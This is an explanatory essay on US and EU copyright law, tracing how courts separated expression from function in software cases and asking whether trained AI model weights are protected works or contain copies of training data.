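# How the idea-expression line in software copyright applies to trained model weights

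## What is in a model file, and what does copyright protect?

For a limited time, copyright lets the author of a book, song, picture or computer program control who may copy, adapt and distribute it. It protects the author's expression but not the ideas, facts and methods in the work, so a historian may retell the events in a rival's book but may not copy the rival's paragraphs. Lawyers call this boundary the idea-expression line. The line is hard to draw for software because a program is both a written text and a working part of a machine, and US courts have dealt with this problem for about fifty years. AI models raise it in a new form, because the valuable part of a model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, whose values are set by an automatic process.

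### What the file contains

The numbers in a model file are the model's weights, also called parameters. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives a rough idea of how such a file would read in words: matrix 5 in layer 3 holds the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on, to the end of the file.

Training produces these values, starting from random ones. To train a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, software runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People decide many things about training, including which texts and training method to use and how the numbers connect to one another (the architecture), but nobody picks the value of a particular weight.

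A weight file does nothing until separate software, called inference software, runs the calculation that the weights describe, and running it does not change the file. Lemley and Cooper (2026) illustrate the output in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* with the phrase "The dog barked at the". The calculation gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability, higher for "cat" than for "moon". The software then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can draw at random according to the probabilities, so that the same prompt can give different answers, or always take the most likely token, which generally gives the same answer each time.

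Henderson and Lemley point out that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the inference software easily, although very small differences sometimes disrupt the results. The legal argument is therefore mostly about the weights rather than the surrounding code.

An engineer can point to the ones and zeros that encode a given sentence in an ordinary text file. With weights, as Lemley and Cooper explain, even the people who trained the model usually cannot say which numbers encode what. Yet training sometimes fits the weights so closely to a particular text that the model can reproduce it. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone gets the text out by prompting.

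A developer who keeps the weights private and lets customers send prompts over the internet has a closed-weight model. One who publishes the file for anyone to download has released an open-weight model. People who have the file can also change it:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the base model, on new data, which alters some or all of its weights.
- A weight delta is what remains when someone subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones; a fine-tuner can publish the delta alone.
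- An adapter is a small set of added weights, often of a kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), that changes how a base model behaves and is useless without it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), does not require the teacher's model file. In a well-known early case, Stanford researchers combined distillation with direct use of another model's weights. They built a small model called Alpaca by taking the open weights of Llama, Meta's family of models, and training them further on text collected from one of OpenAI's closed-weight models, whose weights they never saw.

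### What the law protects

In the United States, copyright protection begins automatically when an author fixes an original work in a tangible form, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's guide *What is Copyright?*. The owner then has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies and, for some kinds of work, perform or display it in public. Anyone else needs the owner's permission, a licence or a legal exception to do these things.

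Copyright covers only the expression in a work. Section 102(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, the federal copyright statute, excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery." The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyrightable Authorship* (2021), a chapter of the agency's manual, gives an example from a 1930 lawsuit over a play. In the plot, a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive and the families make peace. Anybody may use that plot, but the scenes and dialogue that a playwright writes for it are expression.

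Some ideas can be expressed in so few ways that protecting the expression would amount to protecting the idea. In those cases copyright doesn't protect the expression either, and lawyers say that the two have merged. The manual's discussion of merger includes the example of a sculpture of a brightly coloured jellyfish swimming upright. Because jellyfish look like that, the first sculptor to make one cannot stop others from sculpting the same subject.

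For a work to be original, its author must have created it without copying and with at least a minimum of creativity. The Library of Congress (2020) gives the telephone directory as its example of a work that falls short. Effort does not count toward originality, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a directory, so the U.S. Copyright Office ignores the time, effort and money that went into a work. The cost of training a large model, however high, therefore does not help the result qualify for copyright.

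Under the human authorship requirement, copyright protects only works created by a human being. The Copyright Office will not register a photograph taken by a monkey, or the product of a machine that runs randomly or automatically without creative input from a person, such as a loom that produces irregular shapes in the cloth. A work made with a machine, such as a photograph, can still qualify if the machine merely assisted a person who conceived and executed the work.

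A work must also be fixed, meaning captured in a form stable enough for others to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. An improvised speech is not fixed unless the speaker records it. The form makes no difference, and the congressional report that accompanied the 1976 Copyright Act expressly allows for fixation in numbers.

The U.S. Code defines a copy as any material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device". The term therefore covers originals as well as duplicates. If the work is a novel, the first manuscript is a copy, and so is the thousandth paperback. A DVD of a film is also a copy, although people need a player to watch the film.

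A derivative work is a new work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film version of a novel. The statutory wording is broad, but courts treat a work as derivative only if its author took protected expression from the earlier one. A writer who reads two hundred detective stories and then writes her own has not made a derivative work of any of them.

US courts decide whether someone has copied enough to infringe by asking whether the two works are substantially similar. A person who republishes a novel with the characters renamed and a few adjectives swapped still infringes. Courts disagree on how to measure similarity, as Lemley and Cooper note. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, first compares the works objectively and then asks how an ordinary observer would respond. The Second Circuit, which sits in New York, asked in a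 1946 music case whether the defendant had taken too much of what pleases the ears of lay listeners.

Finally, fair use excuses some copying that would otherwise infringe. The standard example is a critic who quotes a few lines of a novel in a review. Judges weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* sets out: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. No set number of words is always safe to copy. The factors favor the critic because a review serves a new purpose and does not replace the book. They weigh against someone who posts the whole novel online, because the copy serves the same purpose as the book and can replace it. AI companies rely heavily on fair use, conceding that their training data contains copies of other people's works but arguing that the doctrine excuses the copying.

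### Two questions about one file

These rules raise two questions about a weight file. The first is whether the weights are themselves a work that belongs to whoever trained the model, which depends on human authorship, originality and copyright's exclusion of methods and systems. The second is whether the weights hold copies of other people's works, such as the novels in the training data, which depends on what counts as fixed, as a copy and as similar.

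Suppose a programmer downloads Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open-weight model with about seventy billion weights, to her office server. She has duplicated a file, but whether she has copied anyone's work in the legal sense depends on the two questions, each of which involves a different possible claimant.

If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, a user needs Meta's permission to download them, and Meta can attach conditions to that permission. If the user breaks a condition that limits the permission itself, Meta may sue for infringement. It may also sue someone who gets the file from that user and never agreed to anything. If no one owns a copyright in the weights, Meta must rely mainly on contract law, and a contract binds only the people who entered into it. Many people get open models from third parties without agreeing to anything.

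The novelist has a separate claim. If the weights hold a copy of her book, the programmer reproduced the book by downloading the file. Lemley and Cooper stress that this would be true even if the programmer never prompted the model for a line of it. Meta's licence does not help her, since Meta cannot license rights it does not own. The programmer would need the novelist's permission or a defence such as fair use. Meta would face the same claim for making and distributing the model.

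All four combinations of answers are possible, and each has a familiar counterpart on paper.

| Are the weights Meta's work? | Do they hold a copy of the novel? | Counterpart on paper | What the programmer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An original novel | Meta's licence |
| Yes | Yes | An anthology of other people's poems, creatively chosen | Meta's licence, and the novelist's permission or a defence |
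| No | Yes | A photocopy of a poem | The novelist's permission or a defence |
| No | No | An alphabetical phone list | No copyright permission, though a contract with Meta may bind her |

The "no" and "yes" in the third row roughly match the conclusions of two of the main academic treatments, at least for some books. Henderson and Lemley think that weights are probably unprotected. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy of a given work inside a model only where that work is easy to extract, so the answer in the second column could change from one novel to the next. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, co-wrote both papers and has represented AI companies in some of the relevant lawsuits, as the second paper discloses. Haviv, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2026) dispute the premise of the "yes", arguing in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that recovering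 training data from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy.

A company could join the two questions by training a model to memorize texts it wrote, then claiming the weights as a compressed copy of its own writing. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone will try this in court, because authors are using the same theory against AI companies.

Lemley and Cooper counted more than one hundred US lawsuits over generative AI pending in 2026. Most challenge the copying done before and during training, and a growing number challenge particular outputs. A court can rule that training was lawful, or that a chatbot's answer infringed a song, without deciding the status of the model file.

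### Which courts, and whose law

Most of the law discussed in detail below is American. Federal trial courts hear copyright cases first, regional appeals courts called circuits review them, and the Supreme Court takes a few. The software rulings come from all three levels, and the best known are the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) and the Supreme Court's *Google v. Oracle* (2021). The Copyright Office decides what to register and publishes its reasoning, but courts are free to disagree with it. As of July 2026, no US court had ruled on whether a model contains a copy of the works in its training data.

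EU legislation sets common rules that national courts apply under the guidance of the EU's Court of Justice, and the United Kingdom has its own statute. Unlike the United States, neither has a general fair use defence, only lists of specific exceptions. The EU also gives the makers of databases a separate right, which the United States does not. European courts have already ruled on the second question, with opposite results. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of German song lyrics, in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. The same month the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The Munich decision is under appeal.

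## How did courts separate expression from function in software?

Lawyers distinguish literal copying, which duplicates a program's code, from non-literal copying, which reproduces its structure, commands or behaviour in new code. US appeals courts accepted in the early 1980s that literal copying infringes copyright. They have disagreed about non-literal copying ever since, and they keep returning to a nineteenth-century dispute over blank bookkeeping forms.

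### Selden's ledger and the software statute

Charles Selden wrote a book that explained his bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it. The forms had an unusual layout that, according to the law professor Charles Duan in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (2026), showed the history of transactions and several account balances together on a two-page spread. An author named Baker then published forms on a similar plan, with the columns and headings arranged differently, and the owner of Selden's copyright sued.

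In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court ruled for Baker, holding that Selden's copyright protected his explanation of his bookkeeping system but not the system itself. Because nobody could use the system without forms like his, others were free to use the forms too. The Court was partly concerned that copyright would give Selden control over the system without the official examination for novelty that a patent requires. It also thought that a book on a useful art would lose its purpose if readers could not apply what it taught.

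Baker kept his own accounts by Selden's method and also supplied the forms to others, and the Court allowed both. Publishers already offered many other bookkeeping forms, so Selden's layout was not the only possible one. Duan stresses these alternatives because many later judges reasoned the opposite way, treating a programmer's choice among alternatives as proof of expression.

Congress wrote the rule into Section 102(b) in 1976, and the phrase "method of operation" comes from the *Baker* opinion. Congress did not decide then whether copyright covered programs. The Copyright Office had been registering them since the mid-1960s while openly doubting that they qualified, and the 1976 Act left the law on computers unchanged until a commission could report. A House committee said only that copyright would protect "the expression adopted by the programmer" and not the processes in the program,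 without explaining what that expression was.

The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) recommended copyright for programs in 1978. One member, John Hersey, dissented, arguing that nobody writes a program for other people to read and that a program is a mechanical substitute for human labour. The majority replied that a program is no more a part of the computer than a videotape is a part of the projector. They conceded that it was difficult to separate a programmer's expression from the underlying process, and left judges to draw the line case by case.

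Congress adopted the recommendations in 1980 with little debate. It added a definition of "computer program" and a new Section 117, which lets the owner of a copy duplicate it as needed to run it or keep a backup. The statute still did not expressly say that copyright covers programs, but courts have inferred this from Section 117, since the permission makes sense only if copying a program would otherwise infringe.

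### Does copyright cover code that only a machine reads?

Programmers usually write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the numbers a processor acts on. In Duan's example, an instruction made up of the numbers 128, 5, 3 and 4 makes one type of processor add the values in memory slots 3 and 4 and put the result in slot 5. Software companies generally sold only the object code, so a copyright limited to source code would have been worth much less to them.

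Franklin Computer sold a machine that could run software made for the Apple II. It copied fourteen of Apple's operating system programs almost unchanged to make this possible, and the name an Apple programmer had embedded in one of them turned up on Franklin's disk. The company admitted the copying but argued that copyright did not cover such programs. The trial judge doubted that copyright covered them and refused to order Franklin to stop.

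The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the trial judge. Judge Sloviter (1983), in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corporation*, wrote that the statutory definition of literary works includes works expressed in numbers, and that the statute covers works people need a machine to perceive. Congress had meant to override a 1908 ruling that a piano roll was not a copy of the music because people could not read it. Code stored on a chip inside the computer was also eligible for copyright.

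Franklin also argued that an operating system was a method of operation and therefore unprotected. Sloviter answered that Apple claimed only its instructions, not the method they carried out, much as someone who wrote an English manual for a complicated machine would claim only the manual. Under her test for whether idea and expression had merged, Apple's programs were expression if other people could write programs that performed the same function. The trial judge had made no findings on that question, so she left it to him.

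Franklin's last argument was that few arrangements of an operating system would run existing Apple software. Sloviter called compatibility "a commercial and competitive objective" with no bearing on merger. Later judges disagreed about whether she was right, and compatibility was an issue in most of the cases that followed.

The ruling matters for AI models because it establishes that a file of numbers nobody reads can be a literary work. It does not help decide whether model weights have an author. People had spent 46 months of labour writing Apple's programs, so the court had no reason to consider numbers that no person chose.

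### Whelan and the protection of structure

Elaine Whelan interviewed the staff of Jaslow Dental Laboratory and then wrote Dentalab, a program to handle the laboratory's orders, invoices, stock and payroll. Her company owned the copyright, and the laboratory sold the program to other laboratories for a share of the price. Rand Jaslow, an officer of the laboratory, saw a market among firms whose computers could not run Dentalab, so he developed a rival program, Dentcom, in a different programming language.

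Nobody alleged that Jaslow had copied any code. Whelan's expert testified that most of the file structures and the screen displays were virtually identical, and that five important subroutines (named blocks of instructions that each perform one task) worked almost identically in both programs. Jaslow's expert conceded that the programs were somewhat similar in overall structure.

In *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al*, Judge Becker (1986) of the Third Circuit reasoned that copying a novel's plot can infringe its copyright even if no sentence is copied, and that programs are literary works too. To separate a program's idea from its expression, he treated the purpose of a useful work as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The purpose of Dentalab, the program at issue, was to help run a dental laboratory. Competing programs did the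 same job with other structures, so Dentalab's structure was expression.

Becker also had an economic reason for extending copyright beyond a program's code. By one estimate he cited, writing the code made up only about a fifth of the cost of developing a program, and designing its structure and logic took far more. Copyright limited to the code would leave the most valuable effort unprotected.

Critics objected that the rule assumes a program contains only one idea. If that idea is as general as "running a dental laboratory", almost nothing in the program is necessary to it, and the first company in a market can claim basic techniques as its expression. The rule is also hard to reconcile with *Baker*, from which Becker derived it. If the purpose of Selden's forms was simply to keep accounts, other layouts would have served that purpose, and under the rule Selden should have won.

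### The filtration test on two versions of OSCAR

Six years later the Second Circuit rejected *Whelan* in a case where the defendant had produced two versions of its program, one with copied code and one without.

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into the form that each of three IBM operating systems required, so the rest of the program could stay the same on all of them. Altai, which sold a competing scheduler, hired a programmer named Claude Arney away from Computer Associates, and he secretly brought ADAPTER's source code with him. He persuaded Altai to build a similar component, OSCAR, and wrote it within months. He copied about 30 percent of its code from ADAPTER without anyone else at Altai knowing.

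Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai then locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER, shut him out of the project and assigned eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR to replace the copied parts. They worked from a description of the operating system services that the program needed. This arrangement is called a clean room because the people who write the new code have no access to the old code. The rewrite took about six months and produced OSCAR 3.5.

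The earlier version, OSCAR 3.4, clearly infringed because Altai had literally copied 30 percent of the code, and Altai dropped its appeal of the $364,444 award. Computer Associates argued that OSCAR 3.5 also infringed because its structure was still substantially similar to ADAPTER's.

To decide that claim, Judge Walker set out a three-step method in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). Lawyers call it the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, or the filtration test. The abstraction step comes from the 1930 lawsuit over the play about two quarrelling families, in which Judge Learned Hand observed that one can describe a play in more and more general terms until the description is too general to belong to the author. Walker had courts treat a program the same way, retracing the designer's work from the code, through the modules and the links between them, to the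 program's overall purpose.

At each of these levels the court then filters out what copyright does not protect:

- Anything that efficiency dictates. A programmer might be able to arrange a set of modules in a hundred ways, but if only one or two of them run efficiently, the arrangement has merged with the idea.
- Anything that outside circumstances dictate, such as the computer's hardware, compatibility with other programs, the needs of the customer's industry or common programming practice. The comparison is with stock scenes in fiction, such as beer halls in a story about Nazi Germany.
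- Anything already in the public domain.

Walker's version of merger is much broader than Sloviter's, because he asked how many ways of performing the function were practical, while she asked only whether another program could perform it at all. He also reasoned that two programmers working independently may both arrive at the most efficient structure, so the fact that their programs share it is weak evidence that one copied the other.

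Walker called what remains after filtering the "golden nugget". In the comparison step, the court asks whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole. The trial judge, George Pratt, had already analysed OSCAR 3.5 in much this way with the help of Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist he had appointed as the court's expert.

| Level of the program | What the judge found | Outcome |
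|---|---|---|
| Object and source code | Virtually no lines identical to ADAPTER's | No similarity to consider |
| Parameter lists (the data that modules pass to one another) and macros (single commands that trigger a series of steps) | Most were in the public domain or followed from the program's function; a few resembled protected parts of ADAPTER | The few that remained mattered too little, and the proof was weak |
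| Services requested from the operating system | The operating system and the scheduling program determined the list | Filtered out |
| Organizational chart | Simple and obvious to anyone who knew what the program did | Filtered out |

Computer Associates therefore lost on OSCAR 3.5. Walker changed only one detail of the procedure. Pratt had filtered the defendant's program, but Walker thought courts should filter the plaintiff's, since the purpose is to find out what the plaintiff owns.

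Computer Associates had warned that companies would stop investing in program design without broad protection. Walker replied that the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist*, five years after *Whelan*, had ruled out effort as a ground for copyright. He expected his test to narrow protection and suggested that patents, which require an invention to be new and not obvious, might suit software better.

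Computer Associates did keep one claim, for theft of trade secrets under state law. The Second Circuit at first agreed that federal copyright law displaced this claim, but changed its mind on rehearing because Arney had broken a duty of confidence, which is a different wrong from copying. Altai wrote OSCAR 3.5 after it knew of his theft, so the rewritten program could still embody stolen secrets even though it contained no protected expression.

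Many courts adopted the test, but it has practical problems. *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* (Butler, 1992) argued that Walker had failed to establish a coherent doctrine. Davis himself later joined four other computer scientists in a brief to a court about the test's complexity. According to Digital Law Online, a legal reference site, part of the trouble is that the test uses terms unfamiliar to the technical experts who must help courts apply it. A deeper problem is that the filter specifies almost only what to remove. Walker admitted that the limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear" and left them for future cases.

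### Menu commands as a method of operation

Users of Lotus 1-2-3, a leading spreadsheet program of the 1980s, chose commands such as "Copy" and "Print" from menus. They could also save sequences of commands as small programs called macros. Borland wrote its own code for a competing spreadsheet but copied the words and arrangement of all 469 Lotus commands so that customers who switched could keep using their macros.

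The First Circuit ruled for Borland in *Lotus v. Borland* (1995). It did not use the filtration test, which it called misleading for this purpose because the test assumes that a program contains protected expression at some base level, and the question was whether the menu commands could be protected at all. The court considered the commands a method of operation because people used them to operate the program, and compared them to the buttons on a video recorder. Lotus's designers had made some expressive choices in naming and grouping the commands, but the court said this did not matter because those choices had become essential to operating the program.

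This reading comes closer to *Baker* than anything in *Franklin* or *Whelan*, but its limits are unclear. The judges said they were not deciding whether the underlying code was copyrightable, but code also operates a computer. Judge Michael Boudin, who agreed with the result, remarked that Section 102(b), taken literally, might seem to exclude most programs. He was more concerned about customers, who had spent time learning the commands and writing macros. A copyright in the menu would have locked them in to Lotus. The Supreme Court divided evenly in 1996, which left Borland's victory in place without setting a national precedent.

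### Copying code to find out how it works

Borland could see the Lotus menus on a screen, but the functional part of a program is often hidden in object code, and an engineer must copy the code to learn it.

Accolade, a video game maker, wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers extracted the object code from Sega's game cartridges, converted it into a form they could read, and compared several games to find what they had in common. From this they wrote a manual describing what the console required, and other engineers used the manual to write Accolade's games. Almost the only Sega code in the finished games was a sequence of about 20 to 25 bytes that unlocked the console. Each game was at least half a million bytes long.

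In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the complete copies of Sega's programs Accolade made while disassembling them could infringe, but that fair use excused them. Disassembly was the only way to reach the unprotected, functional parts of the code, and Accolade had a legitimate reason for wanting them. Forbidding the copying would have given Sega control over ideas and functions that Section 102(b) leaves free.

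The same court went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix made software that let people play Sony PlayStation games on an ordinary computer, which threatened sales of the console. Its engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in control program while developing and testing their substitute. Sony argued that they had copied it far more often than necessary. The judges thought that penalizing repeated copying would only encourage inefficient engineering, and they found fair use because Connectix's final product contained none of Sony's code. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a case about a legal search tool that a company trained on a competitor's text, later raised the question of how far these rulings apply outside software.

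Both decisions excuse copying as a step toward writing an independent program, but they do not allow a competitor to put the copied code into its product, as Franklin did.

### Google v. Oracle

One long fight over software copyright concerned the Java platform, which Oracle acquired when it bought Sun Microsystems. Java SE, the version for desktop computers, gives programmers a large library of ready-made tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers. The code for each task has two parts. The implementing code carries out the task, and the declaring code names it, specifies its inputs and fixes its place in the library's organization. A programmer can use a task knowing only its name, place and inputs.

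When Google built Android, its system for phones, it wanted programmers who already knew Java to be able to use their skills. It wrote all of its own implementing code but copied roughly 11,500 lines of Java SE's declaring code and their organization, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Google LLC v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2021). The copied lines were 0.4 percent of Java SE's 2.86 million, a total reported in the ABA Journal's *Google's use of Java code was fair use*.

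The trial judge ruled that nobody could own the declaring code. He treated the specification of a task as the idea and the code implementing it as the expression. The Federal Circuit, which heard the appeal because the case began with patent claims, reversed him in 2014. It emphasized that Java's designers had unlimited options for naming and arranging the tasks. The judges added that all programs are functional, so denying protection to functional code would leave no program protected. A jury then found that Google's copying was fair use, and the Federal Circuit reversed that result too.

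In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority assumed "purely for argument's sake" that the declaring code was copyrightable and decided the case on fair use, finding that all four factors favored Google.

On the nature of the work, the Court placed declaring code further from the core of copyright than most programs, because it is inseparable from uncopyrightable ideas and gets much of its value from the time programmers spend learning it. The purpose of the use would normally have weighed against Google, which used the code for its original function. Breyer reasoned that almost any reuse of code does this, so he asked instead whether the copying helped create something new. He found that it did, because it let Java programmers use their skills on a new kind of device.

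The amount copied looked small because the Court measured it against all of Java SE. It would have been a much larger share of the declaring code alone. Breyer used the larger total because programmers need the declaring code only to reach the implementing code. On market harm, the jury had heard evidence that Sun was badly placed to succeed in smartphones, and the Court thought enforcing the copyright would harm the public by giving Oracle control over future programs.

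Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, would have decided whether copyright extends to a software interface. He argued that Congress had specifically protected computer code, and that this protection overrode the general exclusion of methods of operation. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*, points out that the Court had agreed to hear that question but left it unanswered. The Federal Circuit's 2014 view therefore still has some force, although a company that copies an interface for a similar purpose now has a strong fair use defence.

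### Europe's answer, and the SAS litigation

European legislation settles more of these questions before they reach court. The EU's Software Directive, first adopted in 1991, protects programs as literary works but excludes the ideas and principles behind them, including those behind their interfaces. It also gives lawful users a right to study how a program works and permits some decompiling to make another program compatible.

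In a case that the Czech software owners' association BSA brought against the Czech culture ministry (C-393/09, 2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Software Directive protects source code and object code, because either would allow someone to reproduce the program. The directive does not protect a graphical user interface, the arrangement of windows and buttons on the screen, because someone could copy it without reproducing the program. Ordinary copyright may still protect an interface as an original creation, but not the parts dictated by their technical function.

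Two years later the same court considered whether copyright protects a program's behaviour. SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write their own scripts in the SAS programming language. World Programming built a substitute that could run those scripts by studying the software in use, without access to SAS's source code. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (C-406/10, 2012) the court held that the directive does not protect a program's functionality, programming language or data file formats. The judges reasoned that protecting functionality would let a company monopolize ideas. They added that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing a program to work out its principles. English courts then rejected SAS's claims, except for those over passages that World Programming had copied from SAS's manuals.

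SAS also sued in the United States, where it relied on the software's input formats and the design of its output. World Programming showed that a number of these elements were unprotected, and SAS did not identify what protected material remained after filtration. A Texas judge therefore dismissed the copyright claim, and the Federal Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2023 over a dissent. Duan cites the judges' disagreement about which precedent governed as evidence that US law remains unsettled.

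US courts reached the same result as European courts on copyright but a different one on contract. In a separate US case, SAS won about $79 million because World Programming had breached a licence and obtained the software by deception.

### What the owner of a program can stop

Under these decisions, a program's owner has strong protection against people who copy the code. This protection covers object code, code on a chip and partial copies such as OSCAR 3.4, even if the copier didn't know the code was stolen. The owner has weak protection against people who find out what the program does and write their own. Altai's second team, Borland and Connectix all did this without being held liable for it. Some decisions protect more than the code. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), for example, unofficial levels for a video game infringed its story without containing its artwork. But these decisions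 concern the kind of content that a film or novel might have.

Copying a model's weight file would correspond to literal copying of a program, and building another model that behaves alike would correspond to imitating a program's function. The software cases therefore offer a model developer real help only against copying of the file, and only if the weights qualify for copyright.

### Is this law consistent?

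Duan thinks courts have not successfully separated expression from function in software. He argues that US law accepts three propositions that cannot all be true: copyright protects computer code, copyright does not protect methods of operation, and code is a method of operating a computer. He sorts half a century of attempts to escape this contradiction into four groups. Some judges, including Sloviter and Thomas, treat Section 102(b) as partly repealed for software. Others protect functional choices whenever the programmer had alternatives, as in *Whelan* and the Federal Circuit's *Oracle* ruling. Walker and Breyer assumed that programs contain some protected expression but never identified it. Lastly, some judges and scholars, including Boudin, come close to saying that the expression is so slight that only literal copying can infringe.

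His own solution is to deny that code is only a method of operation. He calls an element operational if it affects the program's output, the order of its instructions or the contents of memory. Much of what programmers write affects none of these, and he calls it communicative. It includes explanatory comments, spacing and line breaks, the order in which some parts appear, and names that the compiler discards. A subroutine that calculates the volume of a cylinder works identically whether its two inputs are called "a" and "b" or "height" and "radius", but only the second pair helps a human reader. Copyright can protect a combination of enough such choices without protecting any method of operation.

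On this theory, both sides in *Google v. Oracle* argued about the wrong things. Oracle relied on the names and organization of its tasks, which are operational because a program that gets them wrong will fail. Oracle might have had a better case based on the layout, comments and input names in the declaring code, if Google had copied them. In *Lotus*, the order in which commands appeared on the screen did not affect macros and might have been protectable, although users' expectations could also rule out protection.

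The theory also changes how to judge code written by AI. Programmers suing over Copilot, an AI coding assistant, complained that it had reproduced a short textbook function for testing whether a number is even, apart from some line breaks that they dismissed as meaningless. Under Duan's theory, the function's sequence of tests is operational and free to copy, while the line breaks are one of the few expressive things in it.

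I doubt that this theory describes what copyright does for software owners, though it reconciles the statute neatly. An automatic tool can strip comments, change spacing and rename variables in seconds, and leave everything that makes the program valuable. If only those elements were protected, a competitor could apparently run a stolen program through such a tool and sell the result, which courts would be very unlikely to accept. Duan concedes that comments are easy to remove, but he relies on a combination of elements, some of which survive in object code, and expects his theory to change few results.

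There is a good case for the law as it stands, though it is untidy. Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor and a leading critic of broad software copyright, once favoured a special form of protection for programs. She argued for it in 1994 with Davis, the expert from *Altai*, and others, on the ground that a program's value lies in its behaviour rather than its text. According to *Panel 5*, Tushnet's notes on a discussion at a Berkeley symposium in April 2026, Samuelson said there that she had been wrong. She said copyright had done a very good job and had supplied an international standard that brought some stability. She agreed with a questioner that judges had in effect built special protection for software inside copyright by combining merger, stock elements, Section 102(b) and fair use.

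Courts reason differently, but they generally stop people who copy whole programs and allow people who write their own from a description of what the program does. That leaves room for software sales, compatible products and open-source licences, which depend on copyright in code. The law is least predictable when a competitor copies the names, commands or formats that other programs and users depend on. Google litigated for more than ten years before winning on that point, and the next company that copies an interface in the United States will still have to argue fair use on its own facts.

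## Are trained weights themselves protected by copyright?

If someone copies a developer's weight file, the developer can rely on the rule that protects object code only if the weights are a work of authorship. Most scholars who have written on the question doubt that they are, mainly because no person chose the numbers and because the numbers are there only to make the model work.

Developers sometimes act as if they own a copyright in their models' weights. When unofficial copies of Llama appeared online in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners demand the removal of infringing copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. No US court appears to have ruled on whether copyright protects trained weights.

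### Who chose the numbers?

Henderson and Lemley start from how the Copyright Office treats people who prompt an AI system. In guidance from March 2023, the Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, and the software determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office therefore treats the poem as having no human author. Users can own only what they add, such as a creative arrangement of the generated material.

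Henderson and Lemley think training involves as little direct human control as prompting, and perhaps less. One of their examples is a group of researchers who wanted a model to take particular political viewpoints. Model makers typically do this by collecting text that reflects the views they want and updating the weights until the model tends to answer that way. People choose the material and the goal, and the algorithm sets the weights.

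Courts have so far applied the human authorship requirement to AI only in an extreme case. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and named the AI system that generated it as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court could still consider the requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

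*Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not settle whether weights can be copyrighted, because Thaler claimed no human author. A developer registering a weight file would name itself as the author, since a company counts as the author of what its employees create in their jobs, and would point to the decisions those employees made. The harder question is how much human direction is enough for copyright.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is about whether copyright protects an image made with AI. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts on the image generator Midjourney to produce an image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. He argues that this was no different from using a camera, and he relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 public comments for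 its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) and kept its view that copyright covers only expression made by a human. In January 2026, it asked the judge to rule for it without a trial in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A win for Allen would help model developers, who could argue that they too try hundreds of versions and keep the best.

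The comparison with prompts somewhat understates what developers contribute. Their staff assemble the data, design the architecture, train trial versions, measure the results, and change the data or settings until the model behaves as they want. The fact that nobody picked each weight individually can't be decisive, because a photographer doesn't pick the colour of each pixel either.

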